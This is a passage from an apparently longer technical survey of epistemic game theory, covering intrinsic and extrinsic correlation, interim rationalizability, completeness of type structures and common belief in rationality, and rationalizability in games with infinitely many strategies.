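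Bernheim's premise that choices can't affect one another is therefore compatible with correlated beliefs. Independence also requires player 3 to think that learning one opponent's choice would not change her beliefs about the other's. This may be reasonable if she knows a lot about both of them, or if they are strangers with nothing in common, but rationality doesn't imply it. An analyst can assume it explicitly, as one of the restrictions on beliefs in the previous section.

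The source of the correlation must be something that player 3 doesn't observe. If all three players see a coin land heads, and player 3 is certain that the others play U and L after heads, her belief gives probability one to a single profile, so it is independent. Her belief can be correlated only if she is unsure how the coin landed, or what the school teaches. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore apply their independence condition to what a player believes after she receives her information, not before.

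Brandenburger (2007), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, asks whether we can always explain a correlated belief about two players, Ann and Bob, in this way. He supposes that Ann observes a signal $\omega_a$ and Bob a signal $\omega_b$, and that each then chooses separately:

$$p(s_a,s_b\mid\omega_a,\omega_b)=p(s_a\mid\omega_a)\,p(s_b\mid\omega_b).$$

The choices can be correlated only if the signals are. In a game without chance moves, any belief about the choices can be explained by some pair of signals. Each player's signal can be a recommended strategy, with each pair of recommendations having the probability that the belief assigns to that pair of strategies.

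This no longer works for every belief if the game itself gives the players private information. Suppose that Ann and Bob each toss a coin privately before choosing, and that an observer believes the following:

- If both get heads, they never play (U, L).
- If Ann gets tails and Bob heads, they never play (U, R).
- If Ann gets heads and Bob tails, they never play (D, L).
- If both get tails, they sometimes play (U, L).

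Suppose that signals unrelated to the coins explain these beliefs. For some pair of signals, Ann may play U after tails and Bob may play L after tails. The second condition then requires Bob to play L after heads, and the third requires Ann to play U after heads. So with these signals they play (U, L) if both get heads, which contradicts the first condition. Brandenburger adapted this argument from a version of Bell's theorem in quantum mechanics. He concludes that players who behave this way must in some sense be coordinating, perhaps by talking after they have seen their coins. He suggests that a strict non-cooperative theorist could exclude such beliefs but would then need a new theory of correlation in games. The problem doesn't arise in a game without private information, like the three-player game above.

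### Correlation that comes from the players' own beliefs

*Correlated-belief equilibrium* mentions two reasons why a player might hold correlated beliefs. She may think that her opponents use a correlating device, or that their beliefs are correlated. Brandenburger and Friedenberg develop the second reason in *Intrinsic correlation in games* (2008). In epistemic game theory, the players' belief hierarchies are part of the description of a game, so they provide a source of correlation that doesn't rely on anything outside the game. Brandenburger and Friedenberg call this correlation intrinsic, as opposed to extrinsic correlation, which comes from outside signals.

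To isolate intrinsic correlation, they impose two conditions. Let $\mu$ be player 3's belief about the strategies of players 1 and 2 and about their hierarchies, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first condition, conditional independence, is

$$\mu(s_1,s_2\mid h_1,h_2)=\mu(s_1\mid h_1,h_2)\,\mu(s_2\mid h_1,h_2).$$

If player 3 knew both hierarchies, she would treat the two choices as independent. The second condition, sufficiency, is

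$$\mu(s_1\mid h_1,h_2)=\mu(s_1\mid h_1),\qquad \mu(s_2\mid h_1,h_2)=\mu(s_2\mid h_2).$$

Sufficiency means that if player 3 knew player 1's hierarchy of beliefs, learning player 2's hierarchy would not change her expectations about player 1's choice. Without it, player 3 could think that player 2 always has the same hierarchy but plays L when player 1 has one hierarchy and R when player 1 has another. Conditional independence allows this, because the two hierarchies together would determine both choices. But player 2's choice would then depend on player 1's beliefs, which player 2 can't observe.

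Together, the two conditions have the same form as Brandenburger's formula for signals, with hierarchies replacing the signals. They restrict nothing in a two-player game, where each player has only one opponent.

In the three-player game, intrinsic correlation is enough to justify B. Consider this type structure:

| Type | Belief about the other players' strategies and types |
|---|---|
| $u_1$ | certain of $(L,l_2)$ and $(B,b_3)$ |
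| $d_1$ | certain of $(R,r_2)$ and $(B,b_3)$ |
| $l_2$ | certain of $(U,u_1)$ and $(B,b_3)$ |
| $r_2$ | certain of $(D,d_1)$ and $(B,b_3)$ |
| $b_3$ | probability 1/2 on $(U,u_1)$ with $(L,l_2)$, and 1/2 on $(D,d_1)$ with $(R,r_2)$ |

Player 3 thinks that players 1 and 2 either both expect the match (U, L) or both expect the match (D, R), and that each then does what he or she thinks best. Since $u_1$ and $d_1$ have different first-order beliefs, player 1's hierarchy determines her choice, and player 2's determines his, so both conditions hold for every type. Every type is also certain that the others are playing best replies, so the pairs in the table satisfy RCBR. If we add a type of player 3 who is certain of $(U,u_1)$ and $(L,l_2)$, and another who is certain of $(D,d_1)$ and $(R,r_2)$, A and C are consistent with RCBR too. All 12 profiles therefore survive with intrinsic correlation,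 whereas only one survives under independence.

Brandenburger and Dekel instead justify both U and D with a single belief, in which player 1 is certain of B and thinks L and R are equally likely. This makes U and D equally good. If player 1 could have only that hierarchy, player 3 would have no reason to connect player 1's choice with player 2's, and the correlation would have to come from outside the game. The difference doesn't matter here because other beliefs also justify U and D, but in some games no other beliefs are available.

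We can construct such a game by changing the payoffs and giving player 1 two extra strategies, X and Y, and player 2 two extra strategies, V and W:

- Player 1 gets 1 from U or D if player 3 plays B, and 0 otherwise. X pays her 2, except that it pays 0 against (R, B). Y pays her 2, except that it pays 0 against (L, B).
- Player 2 gets 1 from L or R if player 3 plays B, and 0 otherwise. V pays him 2, except that it pays 0 against (D, B). W pays him 2, except that it pays 0 against (U, B).
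- Player 3 gets 0.5 from B if the others play (U, L) or (D, R), and 0 otherwise. A pays her 1 unless player 1 plays D, and C pays her 1 unless player 1 plays U.

Whatever player 3 believes, A or C is worth at least 0.5, so B is a best reply only if player 3 gives each match probability one half. Whatever player 1 believes, X or Y is worth at least 1, so U and D are best replies only if player 1 is certain of B and thinks L and R are equally likely. L and R are likewise best replies to only one belief. Each of these beliefs puts probability only on U, D, L, R and B, so all five actions are correlated rationalizable.

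But if player 1 satisfies RCBR, her hierarchy is the same whether she plays U or D. Her first-order belief is the same in both cases. Her second-order belief is too, because she believes that the others are rational and each of their strategies has only one justifying belief. The same argument applies to her higher-order beliefs and to player 2. If player 3 believes RCBR, she therefore can't attribute the correlation she needs for B to the others' hierarchies. Conditional independence then makes her treat their choices as independent, so B is no longer a best reply. Without B, no belief justifies U, D, L or R either.

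Brandenburger and Friedenberg's conditions therefore define a concept between independent and correlated rationalizability. They can exclude correlated rationalizable strategies, but never independent rationalizable ones. We can give each independent rationalizable strategy its own type, as in the previous section, and justify it with an independent belief, which satisfies both conditions.

The concept is much closer to the correlated version. According to Dekel and colleagues, Brandenburger and Friedenberg show that "most, but not all" correlated rationalizable strategies satisfy their conditions. Du (2009), in *A Note on Intrinsic Correlation*, reports their more precise result that requiring correlation to be intrinsic removes no strategies in games with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without special numerical coincidences. The game with X and Y depends on such coincidences. If player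 3 gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 for a match, several beliefs justify B. Player 1 can then think that player 3 has one of these beliefs when player 1 plays U and another when she plays D. Player 1's hierarchies now differ at the second order, which is enough for player 3 to connect her choice with player 2's. The objection that correlated beliefs need outside signals is therefore a reason to give up correlated rationalizability only in exceptional games.

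Repeated deletion calculates the correlated rationalizable strategies directly from a game's payoffs, but Brandenburger and Friedenberg left open how to do the same for their set. Du (2012), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Higher Order Beliefs about Play*, gives a partial answer. The procedure starts with a best-reply set $Q$ and finds the strategies that only one belief about $Q$ justifies. Among these, it keeps the ones whose justifying belief assigns probability 1 to the opponents also playing such strategies, and it repeats this step until no more are removed. The strategies that remain are those that only one hierarchy of beliefs justifies. If no player has two remaining strategies with the same justifying belief, all of $Q$ is consistent with RCBR and intrinsic correlation. In the game with X and Y, U and D fail this condition. In Brandenburger and Dekel's game, every strategy has more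 than one justifying belief, so no strategies remain and the condition holds.

This test is sufficient but not necessary for Brandenburger and Friedenberg's conditions. It is both necessary and sufficient for a stricter requirement, that each hierarchy leads to one definite strategy and that all players agree on which one. The stricter requirement can exclude strategies even in two-player games. Du also describes a second partial answer, which Peysakhovich found independently in 2009. If players have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs come from the same initial probabilities, then any strategy they use in a correlated equilibrium is consistent with Brandenburger and Friedenberg's conditions.

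### Correlation with uncertain payoffs

So far the players have known the payoffs. If they don't, correlation can matter even with two players, because one player may think that the other's choice is correlated with whatever determines the payoffs. Dekel and colleagues give an example with two payoff states, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Both players think the states are equally likely, and this is common belief. Player 2 always gets 0, and player 1's payoffs are as follows:

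| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1 in $\theta$, 0 in $\theta'$ | 0 in $\theta$, 1 in $\theta'$ |
| **D** | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Player 2 is indifferent, so both L and R are rational. If player 1 believes that player 2 will play L in state $\theta$ and R in state $\theta'$, U is worth 1 to her. If she treats player 2's choice as independent of the state and gives L probability $q$, U is worth

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12,$$

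which is less than 3/5. The state has the same role here as a third player.

Dekel and colleagues define two versions of rationalizability for such games. Types now describe what players believe about the payoff state and about one another's types, and the solution concept adds the beliefs about play. Suppose type $t_i$ gives probability $\pi_i(t_i)(t_{-i},\theta)$ to each combination of opponents' types and payoff state. A forecast $\nu$ is a distribution over opponents' types, payoff states and opponents' strategies that agrees with these probabilities. Under interim correlated rationalizability, a strategy survives a round for type $t_i$ if it is a best reply to some forecast that gives probability one to strategies that have survived for the opponents' types. Interim independent rationalizability also requires the forecast to have the form

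$$\nu(t_{-i},\theta,s_{-i})=\pi_i(t_i)(t_{-i},\theta)\prod_{j\neq i}\sigma_j(s_j\mid t_j),$$

so that each opponent's strategy depends only on that opponent's type. ("Interim" means that each player already knows her own type.) If there is only one possible payoff state, the two concepts reduce to correlated and independent rationalizability.

In the example, if each player has one type, U is interim correlated rationalizable but not interim independent rationalizable. Suppose instead that each player privately draws a red or a blue card, both equally likely. In state $\theta$ the colours match with probability 2/3, and in $\theta'$ they differ with probability 2/3. A player learns nothing about the state from her own card, so it is still common belief that each player thinks the states are equally likely. But if player 1 draws red and thinks player 2 plays L with a red card and R with a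 blue one, U is worth 2/3 to her, which is more than 3/5. So with the cards, U is interim independent rationalizable.

The cards have added types without changing anyone's hierarchy of beliefs about the payoffs. Dekel and colleagues prove that types with the same hierarchy always have the same interim correlated rationalizable strategies, even if they belong to different type structures. Interim independent rationalizability doesn't have this property. Common belief in rationality and in the type structure gives the correlated version. The independent version also requires common belief that forecasts are independent.

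In another of their examples, two players decide whether to bet on the state, again with both states equally likely. Betting costs 1. If both bet, player 2 also pays player 1 an amount of 3 in state $\theta$, and player 1 pays player 2 the same amount in $\theta'$. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to bet in $\theta$ but not in $\theta'$. She then prefers to bet, because betting gives her 2 in $\theta$ and −1 in $\theta'$, an average of 1/2. Player 2 likewise prefers to bet if he expects player 1 to bet in $\theta'$ but not in $\theta$. The correlated version therefore allows both to bet, which is surprising because neither knows the state and together they are certain to lose 2. If each treated the other's choice as independent of the state, betting would be worth −1 on average and neither would bet.

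Dekel and colleagues accept this result. If player 1 doesn't know what determines which of his rationalizable strategies player 2 will choose, they see no reason why her uncertainty about it should be independent of her uncertainty about the state. They also consider a compromise that allows correlation between opponents but not with the state, and find it too sensitive to who counts as a player. Suppose a third person knows the state but can't affect anyone else's payoffs. Player 1 can then believe that player 2's choice is correlated with the third person's, and the third person's with the state, which makes betting rationalizable again. Under the compromise, the analyst would therefore have to include everyone who might know something about the state, even people whose choices don't affect anyone else's payoffs.

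## How rich the type structure must be

Even with two players, where correlation between opponents can't arise, the strategies consistent with RCBR depend on which types the model contains. The proof that RCBR yields all of $S^\infty$ in a complete type structure also assumed compact type sets and continuous belief maps, so it leaves open whether completeness alone is enough.

Friedenberg and Keisler showed there is no such proof. For every finite two-player game in which no strategy is a best reply to all beliefs, they construct a complete type structure in which RCBR holds at no state. Any finite number of orders of belief in rationality is still possible in this structure, and yields exactly the strategies that survive the corresponding round of deletion.

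### A complete structure in which RCBR is impossible

Ann and Bob's original game meets the condition. In that game, D is a best reply for Ann only if she thinks Bob may play R, which is never rational for him. Let each type of either player be an infinite sequence of natural numbers, $(n_0,n_1,n_2,\dots)$. The first entry indicates which strategies are best replies for the type. For Ann, the code is:

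| First entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best replies** | U | M | U, M | D | U, D | M, D | U, M, D |

For Bob, 0 can stand for L, 1 for C, and any higher number for both.

The second entry indicates how far the type's belief in rationality goes. Suppose a type of Ann's has a first entry of 0, 1 or 2. If the second entry is 0 or 1, she isn't certain that Bob is rational. If it is 2, she is certain that he is rational, but not that he believes she is rational. In general, a second entry of $N\ge 2$ means that she believes $R_b^{N-1}$ but not $R_b^N$. If her first entry is 3 or more, D is among her best replies, so she gives R positive probability and can't believe that Bob is rational, whatever her second entry.

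So far these are only labels. To make Ann's labels true, we must give her types suitable beliefs about Bob's types, but which beliefs are suitable depends on what Bob's types believe. Friedenberg and Keisler avoid this circularity by fixing both players' labels first and then choosing belief maps that make all the labels true at once.

Let $P_b^m$ be the set of Bob's strategy-type pairs that have level $m$ or higher according to the labels. All pairs are in $P_b^0$. A pair is in $P_b^1$ if its strategy is one of the best replies that the type's first entry indicates. For $m\ge 2$, it is in $P_b^m$ if, in addition, the type's second entry is at least $m$. Define $P_a^m$ in the same way for Ann, except that types with a first entry of 3 or more drop out at level 2. We can then construct Ann's belief map as follows:

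1. Every type has exactly one label, which consists of a set of best replies and a level. The level is the second entry, or 1 if the second entry is 0 or the first is 3 or more.
2. Every belief fits exactly one label. The belief determines a set of best replies. To find its level, note that no pair is in all the sets $P_b^1,P_b^2,\dots$, because no natural number is at least as large as every other. As $m$ grows, the probability that the belief gives to $P_b^m$ therefore tends to zero. The level is the first $m$ at which this probability is less than one.
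3. Types with the same label still differ in their later entries, which can be any infinite sequence. A standard theorem provides a continuous map from the set of such sequences onto any non-empty Polish space, a broad class of well-behaved spaces that includes the real line. The beliefs that fit a given label form a Polish space, so some continuous map takes the types with that label onto them.
4. Together, these maps reach every belief, so the structure is complete. The combined map is also continuous, because sequences that are close to each other have the same first two entries and therefore the same label.

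Step 3 needs the condition on the game because at least one belief must fit each label in use. At level 1, Ann may have to be certain that Bob will play L without being certain that he is rational. She can do this only if L would be a mistake for some type of Bob's, because if L were a best reply to every belief, being certain that he will play L would imply being certain that he is rational.

When both players have belief maps of this kind, $R^m=P^m$ at every level $m\ge 1$. This holds for $m=1$ because the first entry now correctly indicates the type's best replies. If it holds at level $m$, the types that believe $R^m$ are those with level $m+1$ or higher, so it also holds at level $m+1$.

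U is therefore consistent with any finite number of orders of belief in rationality, since Ann can have a type with first entry 0 and a second entry as large as needed. But RCBR would require a second entry at least as large as every natural number, and no type has one, so no state satisfies RCBR.

The players in this structure always have some doubt about each other. If Ann is at level 5, she gives positive probability to Bob being at exactly level 4. At level 4, Bob gives positive probability to Ann being at exactly level 3, and so on down to level 1, where one player thinks the other may be irrational. The chain can be arbitrarily long, but it always ends this way.

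### What compactness and continuity prevent

A complete structure need not contain a copy of the first small type structure, in which $t_a$ and $t_b$ are certain of each other, but it always contains approximations to these two types. Start with a type $a_1$ of Ann's who is certain of L and a type $b_1$ of Bob's who is certain of U. By completeness, there are also types with

$$\beta_a(a_{m+1})(L,b_m)=1,\qquad \beta_b(b_{m+1})(U,a_m)=1$$

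for every $m\ge 1$. Type $a_m$ has the same first $m$ orders of belief as $t_a$, so $(U,a_m)$ is in $R_a^m$.

If the type sets are compact and the belief maps are continuous, a subsequence of the types $a_1,a_2,\dots$ converges to a type that satisfies every order of belief in rationality. In the structure made of number sequences, the second entry of $a_m$ is at least $m$ for $m\ge 2$, so the second entries grow without bound and there is no limit type.

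Compactness without continuity isn't enough either. Friedenberg and Keisler show this by renaming the types. The set of infinite sequences of zeros and ones is compact, and there is a one-to-one correspondence, measurable in both directions, between these sequences and the sequences of natural numbers. We can therefore use the sequences of zeros and ones as the new names and translate every belief into them. The structure is still complete and RCBR is still impossible, because renaming doesn't change anyone's beliefs about play or about others' beliefs. A subsequence of the types $a_1,a_2,\dots$ now converges to a limit type, but the belief maps are no longer continuous, so the limit type need not believe what the types approaching it believe.

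### All beliefs about types, but not all hierarchies

The structure made of number sequences has no type with the same hierarchy as $t_a$. If it did, U would satisfy RCBR with that type, since a type's hierarchy determines which strategies satisfy RCBR with it. So a complete structure can lack a hierarchy that occurs in a structure with only one type per player.

Completeness doesn't prevent this because it concerns only beliefs about types in the structure. Ann can't be certain that Bob has the hierarchy of $t_b$ if none of his types has it, and Bob can't be certain that Ann has the hierarchy of $t_a$ if none of her types does. Both hierarchies can therefore be missing even though each player can hold every belief about the other's types in the structure.

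Friedenberg (2010), in *When do type structures contain all hierarchies of beliefs?*, asked whether an analyst can tell from the type structure alone that it contains all hierarchies. She proved that a complete structure contains them all if its type sets are compact and its belief maps are continuous. If the type sets are only assumed to be Polish, a complete structure still contains all finite-order beliefs, meaning that for any hierarchy and any $m$, some type has the same first $m$ orders of belief. The set of number sequences is Polish, so the counterexample contains every finite-order belief and lacks only some full hierarchies.

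Because type structures don't refer to payoffs, Friedenberg and Keisler show that complete structures with such gaps exist whenever both players have at least two strategies, even if the payoffs make one strategy a best reply to everything. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) extends the negative result to a version of RCBR that also requires players to be cautious. It gives the same explanation, that complete structures may lack hierarchies found in finite ones.

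This explanation also suggests a repair. Friedenberg and Keisler prove that RCBR yields exactly $S^\infty$ in any type structure that contains every hierarchy found in finite type structures. For any finite game, RCBR yields all of $S^\infty$ in some finite structure, so each strategy in $S^\infty$ satisfies RCBR with some type in that structure. The larger structure has a type with the same hierarchy, and the strategy satisfies RCBR with that type too. Since every strategy that satisfies RCBR is in $S^\infty$, the two sets are equal. The result does not assume compactness, continuity or even completeness.

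A type structure is rich enough for $m$ orders of belief in rationality if it contains the finite-order beliefs found in finite structures. Friedenberg and Keisler prove that every complete structure contains these beliefs, and also those found in structures with countably many types. Completeness is therefore sufficient for any finite number of orders and can fail only when we require all orders at once.

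The condition in the repair is weaker than requiring all hierarchies. To satisfy it, Friedenberg and Keisler put copies of all finite type structures side by side, without connecting them. The combined structure lacks some hierarchies that arise with countably many types, including those in which, for every $m$, some event is believed to order $m$ but not to order $m+1$. Such hierarchies arise in Ariel Rubinstein's well-known electronic mail game, in which players exchange confirmations that may get lost. The structure isn't complete either, because no type assigns positive probability to types from two different copies. Yet RCBR yields $S^\infty$ in it for every game with the given strategies, whatever the payoffs. This avoids the circularity that Friedenberg and Keisler found in structures built for a single game.

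### Second-order beliefs and the axioms of set theory

If the type sets are not assumed to be Polish, a complete structure may also lack low-order beliefs. Friedenberg and Keisler prove that if the standard axioms of mathematics (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) are consistent, they are not enough to prove that every complete structure with continuous belief maps contains all second-order beliefs.

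The second-order belief in the proof is ordinary. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will play U and that she has ruled out R, but he doesn't know what probability she gives to L. He thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. His second-order belief then gives probability zero to each first-order belief that Ann might have.

One can build a complete structure without this belief by taking each player's types to be the numbers between 0 and 1 and treating any two types as equally far apart. Every belief map is then continuous, because no sequence of different types approaches a limit. Every set of types also counts as an event, so a belief must assign a probability to every set. The usual uniform distribution leaves some very irregular sets without a probability, so it does not qualify as a belief here.

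ZFC cannot prove that the uniform distribution extends to all sets of numbers between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, then every probability distribution defined on all these sets gives probability one to some countable set. We can specify such a distribution by a list of points and their probabilities, and there are exactly as many of these lists as there are numbers between 0 and 1. We can therefore match types with beliefs one to one, which makes the structure complete. But each of Bob's types then gives probability one to a countable set of Ann's types, and hence to a countable set of first-order beliefs, so none of his types has the uniform second-order belief.

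A proof in ZFC that all complete continuous structures contain all second-order beliefs would rule out this structure, and so would also prove that the uniform distribution has an extension. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such an extension exists. One could exist only if there were a great many sizes of infinite set between the natural numbers and the real numbers. The continuum hypothesis states that there are none, so if it holds, a complete continuous structure can lack Bob's belief.

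RCBR can still yield $S^\infty$ in such a structure. Since we can choose how to match types with beliefs, we can first give a few types the beliefs of a finite structure in which RCBR yields $S^\infty$. If we then match the remaining types with all the beliefs, the structure is complete, and RCBR yields $S^\infty$ even though the uniform belief is missing.

Friedenberg and Keisler listed two open questions in their 2021 paper in *Economic Theory*. One is whether a complete structure must contain the full hierarchies of all structures with countably many types, not only their finite-order beliefs. An example in the same paper shows that the answer to this question, as worded, is no. The first small structure is finite, and therefore countable, but its hierarchies are missing from the structure made of number sequences.

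The other question, whether ZFC can prove that some complete continuous structure lacks a finite-order belief, still seems to be open. The example with Bob's uniform belief doesn't settle it, because it works only if the uniform distribution has no extension, which is an assumption beyond ZFC. Some later work has moved to other kinds of belief. *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)*, for instance, extends Friedenberg's positive result to the conditional beliefs that players need in sequential games.

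### Technical conditions or assumptions about reasoning

Friedenberg and Keisler conclude that topological conditions can impose substantive assumptions about how players reason. Completeness has a fairly direct interpretation, since it means that the players consider every belief about types. Compactness and continuity have no such interpretation, yet without them the prediction for Ann and Bob can shrink from two strategies each to none. They argue that if the foundation for rationalizability depends on conditions we can't interpret, we don't fully understand what players must think for it to hold.

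The topology itself isn't an assumption about anyone's reasoning, because renaming the types can change it without changing the players' hierarchies. The original structure has continuous belief maps and non-compact type sets, while the renamed one has discontinuous belief maps and compact type sets. Knowing that a type set is compact therefore tells us nothing about the players unless we also know something about the belief maps. In a complete structure, compactness and continuity together guarantee that no hierarchy is missing. The substantive assumption is that the players' possible hierarchies are rich enough, and the repair makes this assumption explicit.

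De Vito supports this reading with a more general result. He remarks that his invariance proof for cautious players is easy to adapt to RCBR, so RCBR yields the same strategies in any two type structures with the same hierarchies. Other differences between the structures, including differences in topology, can affect the prediction only if they change which hierarchies are present. Friedenberg and Keisler compared hierarchies only with those in finite structures, where it is clear which sets count as events. De Vito explains how to extend the comparison to infinite structures.

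Two type structures can generate the same belief hierarchies even though only one of them is complete. Suppose we add a separate copy of the first small structure to the universal structure, which is complete. This adds no new hierarchies, so RCBR still yields $S^\infty$. But the combined structure isn't complete, because no type divides its probability between the small structure and the universal one. Completeness therefore depends partly on how we represent the players' beliefs, not only on the beliefs themselves.

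If types merely represent hierarchies, as Dekel and Siniscalchi hold, the counterexample mainly shows that an analyst who wants to allow for all hierarchies should use a structure known to contain them, such as the universal one, and not rely on completeness alone. Friedenberg and Keisler instead take a type structure to describe what the players consider possible. On that view, the structure made of number sequences is a coherent situation in which Ann and Bob can each be rational and believe in each other's rationality to any finite order, but each is certain that the other does not satisfy RCBR.

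## Games with infinitely many strategies

In a finite game, RCBR yields exactly the correlated rationalizable strategies if the type structure is rich enough. When players choose from infinitely many strategies, such as all prices or all natural numbers, this equivalence can fail even in the universal type structure. The definitions also need more care, because some facts that hold in every finite game no longer hold. These difficulties already arise in two-player games, so this section doesn't need to consider correlation between opponents.

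### Best replies that do not exist

*Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (Chen, Long and Luo, 2005) describes a one-player game in which the player names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number as her payoff. For any $x$ she names, $(1+x)/2$ would give her a higher payoff. No strategy is a best reply, so the first round of deletion removes all of them.

The result changes if we delete only some strategies at first and then compare the rest only with one another. Suppose the first round deletes every number except 0.3. Then 0.3 survives the next round because there is no other number left to compare it with, but it would be deleted if we compared it with all the original numbers. Chen and colleagues prefer comparing with all the original strategies, since nothing justifies choosing 0.3.

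Even if each round deletes as much as possible, the result can depend on whether strategies are compared with all alternatives or only with those that survive. Suppose Ann can name a number strictly between 0 and 1, which she then receives whatever Bob does, or take a gamble that pays her 2 if Bob plays L and 0 if he plays R. Bob gets 1 from R and 0 from L. The first round deletes L and all of Ann's numbers, but not the gamble, which is a best reply to L. In the second round, Ann must be certain of R, so the gamble is worth 0. It remains if it is compared only with surviving strategies, because Ann has no others. But any of the deleted numbers would pay her more, so a comparison with all alternatives deletes the gamble too and leaves Ann with no strategies. A rational player compares a strategy with everything she could do, including strategies she would never choose. RCBR therefore corresponds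 to the operator $\rho$.

Apt makes the same point with two firms that have no costs and set prices above 0 and up to 100. The cheaper firm sells $100-p$ units at its price $p$, and the firms split the profit if they tie. Apt assumes that each firm is certain of a single price for its rival. The best reply to any price above 50 is 50. A price of 50 or less has no best reply, because the firm would want to undercut it by as little as possible. Only 50 therefore survives the first round. Against a rival at 50, a price of 50 earns 1,250, while a price of 49 would earn 2,499. The next round therefore deletes 50 if we compare it with all the original prices, but not if we compare it only with the prices that survived.

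This example depends on the firms' certainty. If they can hold any probabilistic belief, every price below 50 is rationalizable. For instance, a firm may charge 40 because it thinks its rival's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 45. A price of 40 earns 2,400 for sure. At 41 the firm has a one in five chance of losing the whole market, so its expected profit falls to about 1,935, and any price below 40 earns less than 2,400. A similar belief, spread over a narrow enough interval of prices below 50, justifies any other price below 50. Under either comparison, the first round deletes prices above 50 and the second deletes 50 itself.

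### More than infinitely many rounds

Suppose Ann and Bob each name a natural number, and the player whose number comes later in the following order gets 1:

$$0,\,2,\,4,\,6,\,\dots,\ 1,\,3,\,5,\,7,\,\dots$$

All the even numbers come before all the odd ones. The other player gets 0, and both get 0 if they name the same number. The game belongs to a family that Zoble uses to show how long deletion can take.

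Whatever Ann believes, she can make her chance of winning as close to certainty as she likes by naming a late enough odd number. A number is therefore a best reply only if she is certain that Bob's number comes earlier. No number comes before 0, so the first round deletes 0. The second round deletes 2, the third deletes 4, and so on. No finite round deletes 1, because Ann can still be certain that Bob will name a surviving even number.

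After all the finite rounds, only the odd numbers are left. In a finite game, the strategies left at this point would form the final set $S^\infty$. But here no remaining number comes before 1, so another round deletes 1, the next deletes 3, and after infinitely many more rounds none are left.

To describe such a procedure, we number the rounds with ordinals, which continue the counting past the natural numbers. The first infinite ordinal is $\omega$, followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on. An ordinal such as $\omega$, which has no immediate predecessor, is a limit ordinal. The procedure becomes

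$$S^{\alpha+1}=\rho(S^\alpha),\qquad S^\lambda=\bigcap_{\alpha<\lambda}S^\alpha\quad\text{for every limit ordinal }\lambda,$$

and it continues until a round deletes nothing. It must stop at some ordinal, since it can't delete more strategies than there are. The set it reaches is the largest best-reply set, which from here on is what $S^\infty$ means. The definition by best-reply sets needs no change.

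Barton Lipman discovered in 1994 that infinitely many rounds of deletion may not be enough to match common knowledge of rationality. According to Chen and colleagues, he showed that deletion does match it if it continues for as long as necessary. They give their own example, in which a strategy is deleted if another pure strategy dominates it. Each round removes only one strategy per player, and the procedure takes uncountably many rounds.

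RCBR needs no additional orders of belief, however long the deletion takes. In the game with even and odd numbers, naming 1 is consistent with any finite number of orders of belief in rationality. To name 1 and satisfy all of them at once, Ann would have to be certain that Bob will name an even number, but not 0, not 2, and so on. No type can have such a belief, because a probability distribution that gives zero to each even number also gives zero to the set of all even numbers. More generally, the strategies consistent with RCBR still form a best-reply set, so they are all in $S^\infty$.

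### Undominated strategies that no belief justifies

In a finite game, a strategy that is never a best reply is strictly dominated. Zoble notes that this can fail in infinite games. For example, say Bob names a natural number, and Ann either stays out and gets 0 or names a number herself. If hers is at least as large as Bob's, she gets 1, and otherwise she loses 1. Staying out is never a best reply, because whatever probabilities Ann assigns to Bob's choices, she can name a number large enough to make her expected payoff positive. But staying out is not strictly dominated, because every other strategy, even a mixed one, has a negative expected payoff if Bob's number is large enough.

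Staying out is never a best reply. Whatever Ann believes about Bob's choice, some number is large enough to have more than an even chance of matching or beating his, so naming it has a positive expected payoff. But no mixed strategy strictly dominates staying out. If Ann mixes over numbers, Bob can name one so large that hers will probably fall short, which makes her expected payoff negative. It is still negative if she also stays out with some probability.

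The proof for finite games fails here because the minimax theorem doesn't apply. The two orders of choice have different values:

$$\sup_{\sigma}\inf_{\mu}g(\sigma,\mu)=0,\qquad \inf_{\mu}\sup_{\sigma}g(\sigma,\mu)=1,$$

where $g$ is the expected advantage of $\sigma$ over staying out. If Bob is indifferent between all his numbers, repeated deletion of dominated strategies never removes staying out, although a rational Ann would not do it.

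### Events that have no probability

A probability distribution on an infinite set cannot always assign a probability to every subset. We first define it on the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. This also determines the probability of any set that lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. A set is universally measurable if every distribution determines its probability in this way.

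Ann can believe that Bob is rational only if her belief assigns a probability to the event that he is. Bob is rational if his strategy does at least as well as each alternative, which gives one condition per alternative. Each condition may define an event that has a probability, but there can be uncountably many conditions, and the intersection of uncountably many such events need not have a probability.

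This is not a problem for Borel payoff functions, which include all continuous ones. The pairs of strategies and beliefs for which some other strategy does better form an analytic set (a projection of a Borel set), and analytic sets and their complements are universally measurable. Zoble also notes that if the relation between strategies and the beliefs that justify them is universally measurable, so are all the events $R^m$.

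A second difficulty is finding a type for each surviving strategy. The finite construction gave each strategy a belief that justifies it and its own type. With infinitely many strategies, this works only if the rule that assigns beliefs to strategies is measurable, so that we can calculate how likely Bob is to have a belief of a given kind. The axiom of choice guarantees that some rule exists, but not that it is measurable.

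Zoble gives a game in which no rule is measurable. Let $A$ be a set of numbers between 0 and 1 to which the uniform distribution can't assign a probability. Ann and Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1, or one of many side bets on the other's choice. Zoble sets the payoffs so that no side bet is ever a best reply, but the bets make all other justifications very precise:

- A number in $A$ is a best reply only to certainty that the other player will choose 1.
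- A number outside $A$ is a best reply only to the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1.

Every number from 0 to 1 is rationalizable, because both beliefs concern only such numbers. But suppose Ann chooses a number outside $A$ and believes that Bob is rational. She thinks his choice is uniformly distributed. She must also think that he chooses a number in $A$ exactly when he is certain that she will choose 1. Her belief assigns a probability to his being certain of this, and that probability would have to equal the uniform probability of $A$, which doesn't exist. So no type of Ann's can both justify her choice and believe that Bob is rational.

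### From beliefs to types

When a measurable rule does exist, we can turn it into a rule for choosing types. Let $\mu_i(s)$ be the belief chosen for player $i$'s strategy $s$, for every $s\in S_i^\infty$. It must justify $s$ and give probability one to the opponent's surviving strategies. Write $j$ for the opponent, and build a hierarchy for each strategy as follows:

1. The first-order belief is $\delta_i^1(s)=\mu_i(s)$.
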